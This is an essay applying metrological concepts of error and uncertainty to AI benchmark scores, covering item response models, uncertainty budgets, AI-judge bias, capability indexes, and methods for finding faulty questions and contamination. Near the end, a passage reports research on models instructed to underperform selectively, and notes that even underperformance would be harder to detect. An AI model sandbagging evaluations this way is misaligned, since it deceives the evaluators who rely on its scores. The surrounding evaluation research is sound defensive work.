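The draft also changes the definition of a true value. In the 2023 version, a true value is one that makes an equation such as "the length of this rod = 5.34 m" true. Mari and Giordani gave the same analysis in their talk on truth. The notes add that true values are unknowable, except for the constants that define the units, and that a quantity may have one true value or a set of them. For example, if a rod's surfaces are uneven on a scale of about a millimetre and "the length of the rod" is not specified further, values that differ by less than half a millimetre can all be true. According to another note, some approaches do without true values and judge results by their compatibility with one another and their traceability to standards.

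Mari and colleagues recommend a similar solution for uncertainty, which is to make a disputed definition more general until both sides can accept it. This works well for error because the definition leaves open what kind of reference value to use, so people who believe in true values can use one and others can use a certified value.

A statement of error is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference value. A physicist who measured the speed of light as 299,776 km/s in 1941 had an error of zero relative to the value Birge recommended that year, and an error of −16.5 km/s relative to the value that now defines the metre. The draft allows either reference, but only the second error explains why the wartime radar distances came out too short.

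## Treating a benchmark score as an instrument reading

Stating an error means naming a reference value, which requires knowing which quantity someone meant to measure. Benchmark scores seldom come with that information. Suppose an AI system solves 400 of the 500 problems on a coding benchmark. The 400 is an indication, like the 505 on the kitchen scale. "The system got 80%" describes one run of one test, and it would be just as true if the problems were trivial. "The system can solve about 80% of problems of this kind" is a measurement outcome. It covers problems the system hasn't been given, so it needs a measurement model that connects them with the 500.

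### Grading as examination

A grader sorts each answer into one of two classes, right or wrong. Metrologists call a property that has classes but no size, such as a person's blood group, a nominal property, and they call determining it examination instead of measurement. The JCGM expanded its treatment of nominal properties in the VIM4 draft, adapting most of the terms from a 2018 vocabulary for clinical laboratories. In the draft's terms, grading one answer is an examination. The number of right answers is an ordinary quantity because it is a count.

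Examinations can be uncertain too. For example, two graders may disagree about whether a program solves a problem if it gives the right output but takes an hour. The draft refers readers to the clinical vocabulary for the definition of "examination uncertainty" because the two working groups could not agree on measurement uncertainty.

The working group that maintains the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025. According to the JCGM's minutes, participants saw a need for terminology shared by metrologists and AI researchers, and thought that metrological principles could help assure the quality of AI data and results. They also thought that uncertainty matters when AI systems classify or examine things. This applies to benchmarks that use one AI system to grade another, because the grading system is then the examining instrument. The group held the workshop to work out what it could contribute,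 so these views are preliminary and do not provide rules for evaluating a score.

### Capability as an expected score

The simplest measurement model treats the 500 problems as a random sample from a large population of problems. Capability is the share of that population that the system would solve. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of problems, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

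or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Whether the 1.8 points belong in the result depends on the measurand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends stating the statistical model explicitly. According to Executive Gov, the report separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of problems adds no uncertainty, because only those 500 count. People who consult a score usually want generalized accuracy. But benchmark authors rarely draw problems at random. They write or collect them, so the population consists of whatever problems they might have written or collected.

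In *Position* (2026), Jo and Wilson argue that nearly all AI evaluations rely on this model without stating it. Psychologists call it classical test theory, and write an observed score *φ* as

*φ* = *θ* + *ε*,

where *θ* is the "true score" and the error *ε* averages zero. The name is misleading for anyone used to metrology. The cook's scale gave readings that averaged 505 g in the long run, although the flour had a true mass of 500 g. The true score of a test corresponds to the 505, because it is the average over endless equivalent versions of the test. If the benchmark's authors habitually gave away part of the answer in the wording, the extra marks would recur in every version and count towards the true score. The theory has no separate term for a constant bias.

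### Ability and difficulty

An average score also ignores how hard the questions are. An item response model separates the two by giving each system an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. The simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

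If all 500 problems have a difficulty of 0, a system that scores 80% has an implied ability of about 1.39. If they all have a difficulty of 1, a system with the same score has an implied ability of about 2.39. The first system would score only about 60% on this harder test. Identical indications can therefore give different outcomes, much as the steel rod with the higher reading turned out to be the shorter one.

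No question has a certified difficulty, so evaluators estimate the questions' difficulties and the systems' abilities from the same answers, given by many systems. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, so the answers determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties, and the zero of the scale is a convention.

Under the Rasch model, two systems that solve the same number of problems on the same test have the same estimated ability, whichever problems they missed. A common extension multiplies the ability by a slope for each problem, which gives more weight to problems that separate strong systems from weak ones. Two systems that each solve 400 problems can then have different estimated abilities. An evaluator can therefore change the result by choosing a different statistical model, without running the test again.

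### Four readings of the same answers

Jo and Wilson examined how much such choices matter. They gave seven small open-weight language models (1 to 7 billion parameters) eight tasks, such as picking the longer of two words or the more sarcastic of two sentences. They put each question in 20 wordings and analyzed the answers with four theories of capability.

Two of these were the average score and an item response model. The third, a cognitive diagnostic model, divides capability into skills. To work out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a test-taker needs both addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills gets the answer right except for an occasional slip, and someone who lacks either skill gets it right only by a guess or a shortcut. The fourth theory arranges the skills in a network, so mastering one can depend on mastering another.

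The average score and the item response model ranked the language models in mostly the same order. But one language model that was equally accurate on two tasks got a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. The two skill-based theories, the diagnostic model and the network, gave different estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. Some language models did badly at recommending films. In the diagnostic model, the only possible explanation was weak social reasoning. The network also included a lack of knowledge about the world as a possible explanation, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

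Jo and Wilson do not claim that any of the four theories is correct, but evaluators can still test them against one another. One test is to ask the models factual questions about films that involve no social reasoning, which is the same kind of check as putting a suspect thermometer in ice water. If the models failed at films because they lacked knowledge, they should fail these questions too.

Accuracy also depended on wording. Scores on a task's original questions were up to 15 points above or below the average over the rewordings. On questions about causation, a smaller model outscored a larger one in both the Qwen and Gemma families with the original wording, but averaging over wordings reversed both results. Scores for two stronger models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, shifted by only about 0 to 8 points on the film task, so wording may matter less for current models than for the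 small ones.

Adding questions does not necessarily fix this, because the same people usually write all of them in a similar style. Averaging over rewordings helps if the effects of wording cancel out across all the natural ways of asking a question. Jo and Wilson have to assume that they do, since nobody can observe all those wordings. The assumption is partly a decision to define "capability" as average performance across them. Under that definition, a system that understands a question only when it begins with "Q:" counts as less capable than it would if every question had to begin that way.

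### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark also stops showing which new systems are better once they all score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks through the systems that were tested on more than one of them. For example, one system might be tested on an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and another system on the intermediate one and a new one. The intermediate benchmark then connects their results, even though no system was tested on both the old and new benchmarks.

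The model has the same shape as the item response model, but applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1/(1 + e^−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)).

Here *C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and the slope *α*_b describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted all three sets of numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

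As a check, Ho and colleagues compared the capabilities with time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. A linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation. The two instruments agree, as Tal's account requires, but this is a fairly weak test because both quantities have risen steadily for years, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated.

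Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. They also accept that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight in the fit, even though the models' answers stayed the same.

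Epoch AI, the research organization where Ho works, maintains a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose overview lists 41 component benchmarks. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no uncertainty on the scale, just as the old prototype kilogram had none. In 2026 the organization switched to a Bayesian method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) recommends because its uncertainties are better justified. Every other model now has a 90% interval for its position relative to the two anchors. In November *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

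Epoch AI warns that an index value is meaningless by itself and that existing values may change when new results are added to the fit. But the value of 174 can be used to predict benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model at 174 should therefore score about 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. If it scored 70% on WeirdML, the index, the benchmark's estimated slope or the way someone ran the test could be wrong.

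The spacing of the scale is harder to test. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that spacing comes from the logistic curve. If the upper part of the scale were stretched and the curve changed to compensate, the new curve would fit the scores equally well. Makers of early thermometers had a similar problem with evenly spaced marks.

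Scores of exactly 100% cause another difficulty, because the Bayesian method cannot handle them. Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 22 points. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement value affects the index. This choice matters more as systems improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the AI evaluation organization METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

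### An uncertainty budget for 80%

An evaluator can draw up an uncertainty budget for the 80% coding score, like the one for the steel rod, with generalized accuracy as the measurand. The figures below are illustrative.

| Source | Basis for the figure | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of problems | Differences in success rate between problems | 1.5 |
| Repeated runs | Changes in the system's answers to the same problem | 0.9 |
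| Prompt and tools | Results of an earlier study | 3.5 |
| Grader | Limits of ±3 points from a check by hand | 1.7 |
| Combined | Square root of the sum of squares | 4.3 |

The first two rows divide the 1.8 points from the simple formula. Suppose the system always solves 72% of the problems, never solves 12%, and solves the other 16% half the time. Most of the variation then comes from which problems the benchmark happens to include. Repeating the test reduces only the 0.9 points that come from variation between runs.

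Reruns can also mislead. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked AI judges to score the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, because the software relaying the requests was returning stored replies. Anyone who overlooked this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

The figure for prompt and tools is a Type B evaluation, taken from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that systems carry out by typing commands. The trials used six harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools. Some harnesses suited some models better than others, and this variation had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which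 account only for reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The 3.5-point figure excludes any advantage that a harness gives to every model, so it may be too low for an absolute score.

Differences in prompts and tools probably also explain many disagreements between published scores. Epoch AI ran one model 16 times and averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, while others had reported different figures. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not trace it further, because evaluators often do not report their prompts.

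With a coverage factor of 2, the coding score becomes 80% ± 9 points. Using 5,000 problems would lower the combined uncertainty only from 4.3 to 3.9 points. Running the original 500 problems with six different harnesses would lower it to about 2.7 points and take fewer runs in total.

Error budgets differ greatly between benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing found that differences among questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and the prompt for less than 3%. On AILuminate, where AI judges decide whether responses are safe, the choice of judge accounted for 44%, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 17%.

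Even the MMLU figure depends on a decision about what to count. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which did not tell models to answer with a letter and so led to many responses being cut off before the answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Excluding them is reasonable if the measurand is knowledge of the subjects, but less so if it includes coping with vague instructions.

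An evaluator who ignores these sources can become more confident but less accurate. Messing simulated evaluations based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, but used AI judges instead of voters. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the target in only 78% of simulations. With 100 comparisons, the intervals did reasonably well because they were wider. Adding comparisons narrowed the intervals but did not remove the error from using only one judge and prompt.

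Some uses of a score need only part of the uncertainty budget. A developer who wants to know whether a change improved a system can keep the problems, harness and grader fixed. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are mainly tools for this kind of quick comparison, but reply that the developer is still assuming which variation is noise. A change that helps with one harness may do nothing with another.

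### When a judge prefers one system

The grader's contribution is hardest to reduce when a judge favours a particular system. Suppose a judge likes long answers, and one of two systems always writes at length. The judge will give that system extra marks on the first question and on the ten-thousandth. Anand calls this the system-by-judge interaction and writes the variance of the error in comparing systems as

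*σ*²_si/*n*_i + *σ*²_sj/*n*_j + *σ*²_sij/(*n*_i*n*_j) + *σ*²_e/(*n*_i*n*_j*n*_r).

The numbers of questions, judges and runs are *n*_i, *n*_j and *n*_r. The first term covers systems that do unusually well on particular questions, and the second covers judges who favour particular systems. The third covers effects specific to a combination of system, question and judge, and the last is random variation between runs. Only the second term lacks *n*_i, so adding questions cannot reduce it.

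This puts a ceiling on reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems as the judges see them. If *σ*²_s is the variance between systems, the reliability of a single judge with unlimited questions is

*σ*²_s/(*σ*²_s + *σ*²_sj).

Anand estimated the ceilings from 350,000 judgments, most of them scores from 0 to 5. The main study covered four sets of questions, with 42 systems on each of the three public sets. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversation, a panel of nine judges gave a ceiling of 0.60, well below the conventional minimum of 0.8. But the panel included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798, and the ceilings for the other three sets exceeded 0.8. The height of the ceiling therefore depends on which judges someone would consider using, although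 its existence follows from the algebra.

Changing the judges' task helped more than adding judges. With MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions took 3 judges instead of 18. Asking judges which of two answers was better almost removed the ceiling, raising it to 0.986, though that estimate comes from only 11 systems. But the comparison introduced a different error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal this error, but evaluators can correct for it by swapping the answers and averaging the results, as a chemist swaps the loads on a two-pan balance.

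A panel of judges, like any group of similar instruments, can also share the same error. If the judges all score long answers higher, they will agree, and their shared bias will count as a difference between the systems. Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so five judges from one company provide a weaker check than five independent judges would. Detecting a bias that all the judges share requires outside evidence, such as grades from human experts.

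### What "coding ability" leaves open

The budget assumed the measurand was the share of similar problems the system would solve. Many people would report the same result as the system's coding ability, which is much less specific. The term does not specify which programming languages count, whether the work is writing new functions or repairing large old programs, how many attempts the system gets, how much computing it may use, or whether code has to be readable as well as correct.

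Suppose perfect measurements would show that the system solves 88% of short exercises in Python, 80% of repairs to existing programs and 64% of problems in rarely used languages. Each figure fits the description "coding ability", just as each thickness of the uneven sheet fitted "the thickness of the sheet". Their standard deviation is about 12 points, nearly three times the combined uncertainty in the budget. This is definitional uncertainty, which would be the largest entry in the budget and would not be reduced by more problems or better judges.

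Statistical analysis of the scores does not reveal this entry. Messing notes that the method cannot show whether a benchmark's items cover what people want to measure, and gives the example of a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech. Such a test could give a very precise result and still miss part of what most people mean by toxicity.

Evaluators can narrow the measurand instead. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state what a higher score is supposed to mean and which conditions they held fixed. Evaluators can also average over many kinds of coding, but then someone has to choose the weights. A bank that needs old COBOL programs repaired has little use for such an average. It can ask for a score on COBOL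 repairs, measured with the harness and number of attempts its own staff would use.

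## When a benchmark score can be called erroneous

A bank that asks for a score on COBOL repairs has specified its measurand, but the score could still be wrong. The meaning of "wrong" depends on which account of error the bank accepts. Suppose the developer of the system that solved 400 of 500 coding problems reports that the system can solve 80% of problems of this kind.

If a system has a true capability value, a reported score is wrong to the extent that it differs from that value. A reported score of 80% is 8 points too high if the system would solve 72% of all problems of that kind. Nobody can calculate this error, because nobody can run every such problem. A vague measurand makes it even harder to call the score wrong. If "coding ability" is compatible with any value from 64% to 88%, there is no fact about whether 75% or 80% is right, although 95% would be wrong on any reading.

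On the uncertainty view, the developer's claim is faulty if its stated uncertainty is too small. A developer who reports 80% ± 1.8 points has left out the effects of prompts, tools and the grader. Anyone who knows about those effects can object without knowing the system's capability. But a report of 80% with a standard uncertainty of 4.3 points can be a sound evaluation even if the system would solve only 68%.

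Under the VIM4 draft's wording, an error needs a reference value, which evaluators can sometimes supply for accuracy on a fixed set of questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place among the models tested after other researchers removed faulty questions from GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems. With the revised score as the reference value, the old score minus the revised one is an error with a definite sign and size. Capability has no agreed standard that could serve as a reference value.

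On the model-based view, two inconsistent results are enough to support a claim of error, but they do not show which result is wrong.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

Suppose the same system takes a second coding benchmark, also with 500 problems, and solves 225 of them, or 45%. From other systems' answers, evaluators have estimated that every problem on the first benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and every problem on the second a difficulty of 1. Rearranging the Rasch formula gives the ability that each score implies:

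*θ* = *b* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The first benchmark gives 0 + ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, and the second gives 1 + ln(0.45/0.55), or 0.80. The standard error of each estimate is 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.11 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The gap between the estimates is 0.59, about four times its combined standard error of 0.14. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 20,000 tries.

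If the system's ability were 1.39, it should have solved about 298 problems on the second benchmark, but it solved 225. If its ability were 0.80, it should have solved about 345 on the first, but it solved 400. The best compromise, an ability of 1.04, predicts scores of 74% on the first benchmark and 51% on the second, and fits neither result.

These standard errors cover only the chance variation in the answers. If the evaluators add the contributions of prompts, tools and the grader from the earlier uncertainty budget, the standard errors grow to about 0.27 and 0.18. The gap is then only 1.8 times its uncertainty, so the two results are compatible by the usual standard. Whether the scores conflict therefore depends on which sources of uncertainty the budget includes. The larger standard errors assume that these sources affect the two benchmarks independently. If the evaluators used the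 same tools and grader for both, much of the effect may cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

| Explanation | What would have to be true | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The ability is 0.80, and the system had memorized about 36% of the first benchmark's problems | Write new problems of the same kind |
| Wrong difficulties | The second benchmark's problems have a difficulty of 1.59 | See whether other systems also fall short on it |
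| Poor test setup | The ability is 1.39, and the second test loses about a quarter of the correct answers | Read the failed attempts and rerun the test |
| Two abilities | The system is better at the work in the first benchmark than at the work in the second | Give it other tests of each kind of work |

Evaluators have met versions of all four. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks on their scale, because few models do well on them yet and low scores give little information about where the curve rises. Difficulty can also change with the language of the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translations of MMLU with the English original. Difficulty shifted significantly for 21% of the questions in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. An evaluator who calibrates a question in English therefore cannot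 assume that its difficulty will be the same in other languages.

A poor setup can produce a much larger gap than the one in the example. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) first tested the model Qwen2.5-7B on 200 GSM8K questions with a limit of 320 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which cut off about 30% of the answers. They then raised the limit to 768 tokens and set the grading program to accept boxed answers, the format the model usually used. The same model's score rose from 71% to 93%. On the Rasch scale, the difference is 1.7 units, nearly three times the gap between the two coding benchmarks.

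Ho and colleagues' single scale predicted lower coding scores and higher image scores than Claude models achieved, and the pattern was reversed for Google's Gemini models. They took this as weak evidence that the companies had optimized their models for different tasks. On that reading, no score was wrong, and the mistake was to expect one number to predict both abilities. Evaluators have to decide whether a second quantity explains more than an error would, as with the rod that had one length at its rim and another at its centre.

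### Finding faulty questions

Truong and colleagues turned this kind of misfit into a method for finding bad questions. They began with the common practice of summarizing a system's results by its mean score, which makes sense only if the total contains everything the answers can reveal about ability. Suppose two systems have the same total, and their answers differ only in that one solved question *j* and the other solved question *k*. That difference must then reveal nothing more about their ability, so the odds of solving *j* must be the same multiple of the odds of solving *k* for weak and strong systems alike. This condition leads to the Rasch model, provided that a system's answers are independent of one another once its ability is fixed. People who rank systems by mean score therefore implicitly accept the Rasch model.

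Under the Rasch model, a stronger system is more likely than a weaker one to solve any given question, so systems that solve one question should tend to solve the others. A question that strong systems miss and weak ones solve breaks this pattern. Truong and colleagues collected the answers of 40 to 91 language models on each of nine benchmarks and ranked the questions by their average correlation with the rest. Experts then examined the 50 most suspicious questions on each benchmark. For example, a native speaker checked the Thai exam, and two licensed medical professionals checked the medical tests. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws.

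Some of the faults were in the grading or the questions, not in the models. For a GSM8K question about what a customer paid for popsicles and ice cream bars, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai grammar question, the software that converted a scanned exam into text had apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as the numeral for three, which left no correct option.

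The 84% figure is the best of nine, and faults were common to begin with. Reviewers who checked the first 100 GSM8K questions in order found about 30 faulty, nearly all because of the grading program, so picking questions at random would also have found many faults. The method can also flag a sound question, because one that calls for an unusual skill may correlate negatively with the rest. But the experts could settle each case by reading the question, the answer key and the models' answers, which provide a different kind of evidence from the correlations.

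Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more flexible curve,

P(match with the key) = *c* + (*d* − *c*)/(1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

Here *a* is the slope, *c* is the chance that a very weak system matches the answer key, and *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. If the key is right, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. They flagged the questions that the second curve fitted better, where stronger systems were less likely to match the key. One flagged question was about business etiquette in Japan. The answer marked as better in the key includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

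Land and Bikel applied this method to 114 models and almost 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. It flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, the precision for wrong keys was 95%. However, GPT-5.4 made these judgments, using assessments from several strong models, so both the flag and the check depend on strong models disagreeing with the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but strong models may still share mistakes, for instance by all choosing the same plausible wrong answer while weak models guess. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review. Truong and colleagues checked far fewer questions, but they used human experts, whose judgments are better evidence of errors.

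According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could reject correct repairs to a program. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept for the Verified version. Faults remained, so OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. It has since audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes the automated pipeline used for that audit, which reviews the models' attempts and the records of how they failed. Such a record can show that a test rejected a working repair, regardless of the curve the scores follow. But choosing problems that a strong model fails will mostly turn up faults that lower scores, and would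 tend to miss tests that raise scores by accepting bad repairs.

### Finding contamination

Contamination is harder to confirm, because few people outside a company can inspect its training data. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it by checking whether noise improved 12 models' answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. In the clean condition, one copy of the model passed on the question as completely as it could, and another copy answered using only that message. In the noisy conditions, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy received all their messages together. Song and colleagues reasoned that noise should not help unless the fragments revive a memory of the original question.

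The model scored higher than in the clean condition in 62 of the 108 noisy runs, including 10 of the 12 runs with eight noisy copies. As the number of copies rose from one to nine, wrong answers that became right increased from 112 to 180, and right answers that became wrong fell from 150 to 116.

These gains are weak evidence of contamination. Any gain counted, even one question out of 100, and all nine noisy runs of a model were compared with the same clean score, so one clean run that scored low by chance could make all nine look suspicious. Eight noisy runs scored exactly zero, far below what guessing would give, which suggests that something had broken. Without those runs, noise helped more often than it hurt, but repetition could explain this. The clean condition used one message and the noisy conditions used up to nine, so one copy could supply text missing from another. Comparing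 against nine clean messages, or testing a model the researchers had contaminated on purpose, would have separated the effect of noise from the effect of repetition.

Wrong answer keys offer a sharper test, because a pupil who reproduces the misprints in an answer sheet has probably seen the sheet. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers), agreed 78% of the time with the keys they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark's questions by accident or tuned it towards the benchmark. Land and Bikel say nobody can tell which explanation is right from the answers alone, and the training data are not public.

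Planted contamination shows how well such methods can work when the truth is known. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, fitted abilities and difficulties to the answers of 18 leading models. For each answer they calculated a residual,

(*y* − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the chance of success that the fit predicts. If a model had a 5% chance and succeeded, the residual is 4.4. Li and colleagues then changed some wrong answers to right ones. When they compared the altered answers with a scale they had fitted beforehand to the clean data, an altered answer had a larger residual than an unaltered one more than 99.5% of the time. When they refitted the scale to the altered data, the method still beat chance but missed more, because the new abilities and difficulties had absorbed part of the contamination. They had also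 made the task fairly easy by altering answers where weak models had failed hard questions. A strong model that has memorized a question it could probably have solved anyway leaves almost no trace.

Scores can also be too low because a model fails on purpose. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, reports that when some models were instructed to underperform selectively, misfit statistics caught at least 80% of the cases. These statistics can flag a model that misses easy questions while solving hard ones. A model that lowered its success rate evenly should be much harder to catch, because its answers would look like those of a less able model.

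### How far the comparison with clocks holds

All these methods involve looking for inconsistent results, as physicists do when they compare atomic clocks. But physicists have a theory that predicts the size of each correction before they compare the clocks. No theory predicts how many points a leaked question adds to a score, so knowing exactly which questions leaked is not enough to calculate the correction. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models from different families on the same 100 leaked GSM8K questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 12.5 points in one model and by 46 in another, compared with questions they had not leaked.

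Benchmarks are not fully independent of each other, and neither are models. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K and in the answer keys of another test reappeared in later benchmarks whose makers had copied the questions. Truong and colleagues warn that evaluators often have fewer than 100 models, many with similar training data and designs, whereas makers of human exams have thousands of varied test-takers. Their method found more faults when they used models from more organizations, and they recommend using models from at least ten organizations.

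The difficulties in the Rasch example were estimated from other systems' answers, so an error those systems share can be completely hidden. Suppose they had all seen the first benchmark during training, and this helped each of them as much as 0.59 units of ability would. The fitted difficulties of that benchmark's problems would then be 0.59 units lower than they should be for a system that had never seen them. A contaminated system would show no gap between the two benchmarks, and an uncontaminated system's estimated ability on the first would be too low. Physicists avoid this problem when they calculate a clock's corrections from its own temperature and magnetic field.

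A good fit may also reflect too little data. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) gives a formula for how visible a misfit is when a system answers the same question *N* times. If *p* is the system's actual success rate and *δ* is its distance from the predicted rate, the average squared residual is about

1 + *Nδ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the fit predicts that a system will solve a question 80% of the time, but the system solves it half the time. The fit statistic is 1.36 with one attempt, which is inside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that test makers traditionally accept, and about 15 with 40 attempts. In one real fit, to 183 questions and nine models, the statistic averaged 1.01 with single attempts, which looks almost perfect, but repeated attempts showed that the fit was poor.

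A defender of the model-based view can reply that coherence comes in degrees. Li and colleagues' method was much more sensitive because they had a clean earlier scale. Evaluators who keep such scales, repeat each question and use varied models can detect more errors than those who do none of this. Evaluators may also be able to make progress without a theory, just as people compared and improved thermometers long before they could explain why mercury expands as it does.

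The comparison with thermometers is only partly fair, because early thermometer makers could return to melting ice as often as they liked, and publishing its temperature did not change it. A published benchmark's questions, however, can enter the training data of later systems. An open-weight model might serve as a fixed point instead, because anyone who has kept a copy can run it on a new test. That would show whether the new test is harder than the old one for that model, but not whether it is harder for other kinds of models.

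The most promising reply is that evaluators can intervene by rewording a question, lengthening the time allowed or replacing the tools, then checking whether the score changes as a particular explanation predicts. Evaluators established why Qwen2.5-7B had scored 71% by using a longer answer limit, and they didn't need a theory of mathematical ability to do so.

Rewording a benchmark's questions can miss much of the contamination it is meant to detect. A system that has memorized a question's wording should do worse when the wording changes. Opoku and Banahene tested five open models this way on two benchmarks and found no sign of contamination. They then measured how much the check could have missed, using four models they had contaminated themselves. On average, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing the two would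 reveal only 6 of the 25 points. About 76% of the gain stayed hidden, with an interval from 50% to 113%, so the data do not rule out that the check missed all of it.

On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the check failed altogether. A leak raised one model's accuracy by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 on versions with a reworded question but the same answer options. The model had learned the text of the correct option, which appeared in both versions. Rewording the options too still left about 20 points of the gain. Agreement between scores on the original and reworded questions therefore cannot reveal an error that affects both.

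Newly written problems share less with the originals. Opoku and Banahene mention a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, on which some model families scored up to 8% lower than on GSM8K itself and others scored about the same. But the new problems may be harder, so the evaluator has to rule out a difference in difficulty before attributing lower scores to contamination.

The deliberate leak may be the more useful intervention because it gives evaluators a known amount of contamination. They can use it to calibrate the detector, even though they cannot calibrate the benchmark. When Opoku and Banahene repeated the training on ARC without any leak, the apparent effect was at most 2 points, so the training itself had not produced the large gains. Their findings may not apply to large commercial models, which are trained on leaked questions mixed with vast amounts of other text. But they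 do show that passing a rewording test is poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

### The operationalist's answer

An operationalist would say that none of these scores was wrong. On this view, Qwen2.5-7B's scores of 71% under one procedure and 93% under another are both correct, and the mistake was to read the first as the model's ability in arithmetic. Likewise, a contaminated system that solves 400 of 500 problems has solved them, and the only error is to infer that it would do as well on new problems.

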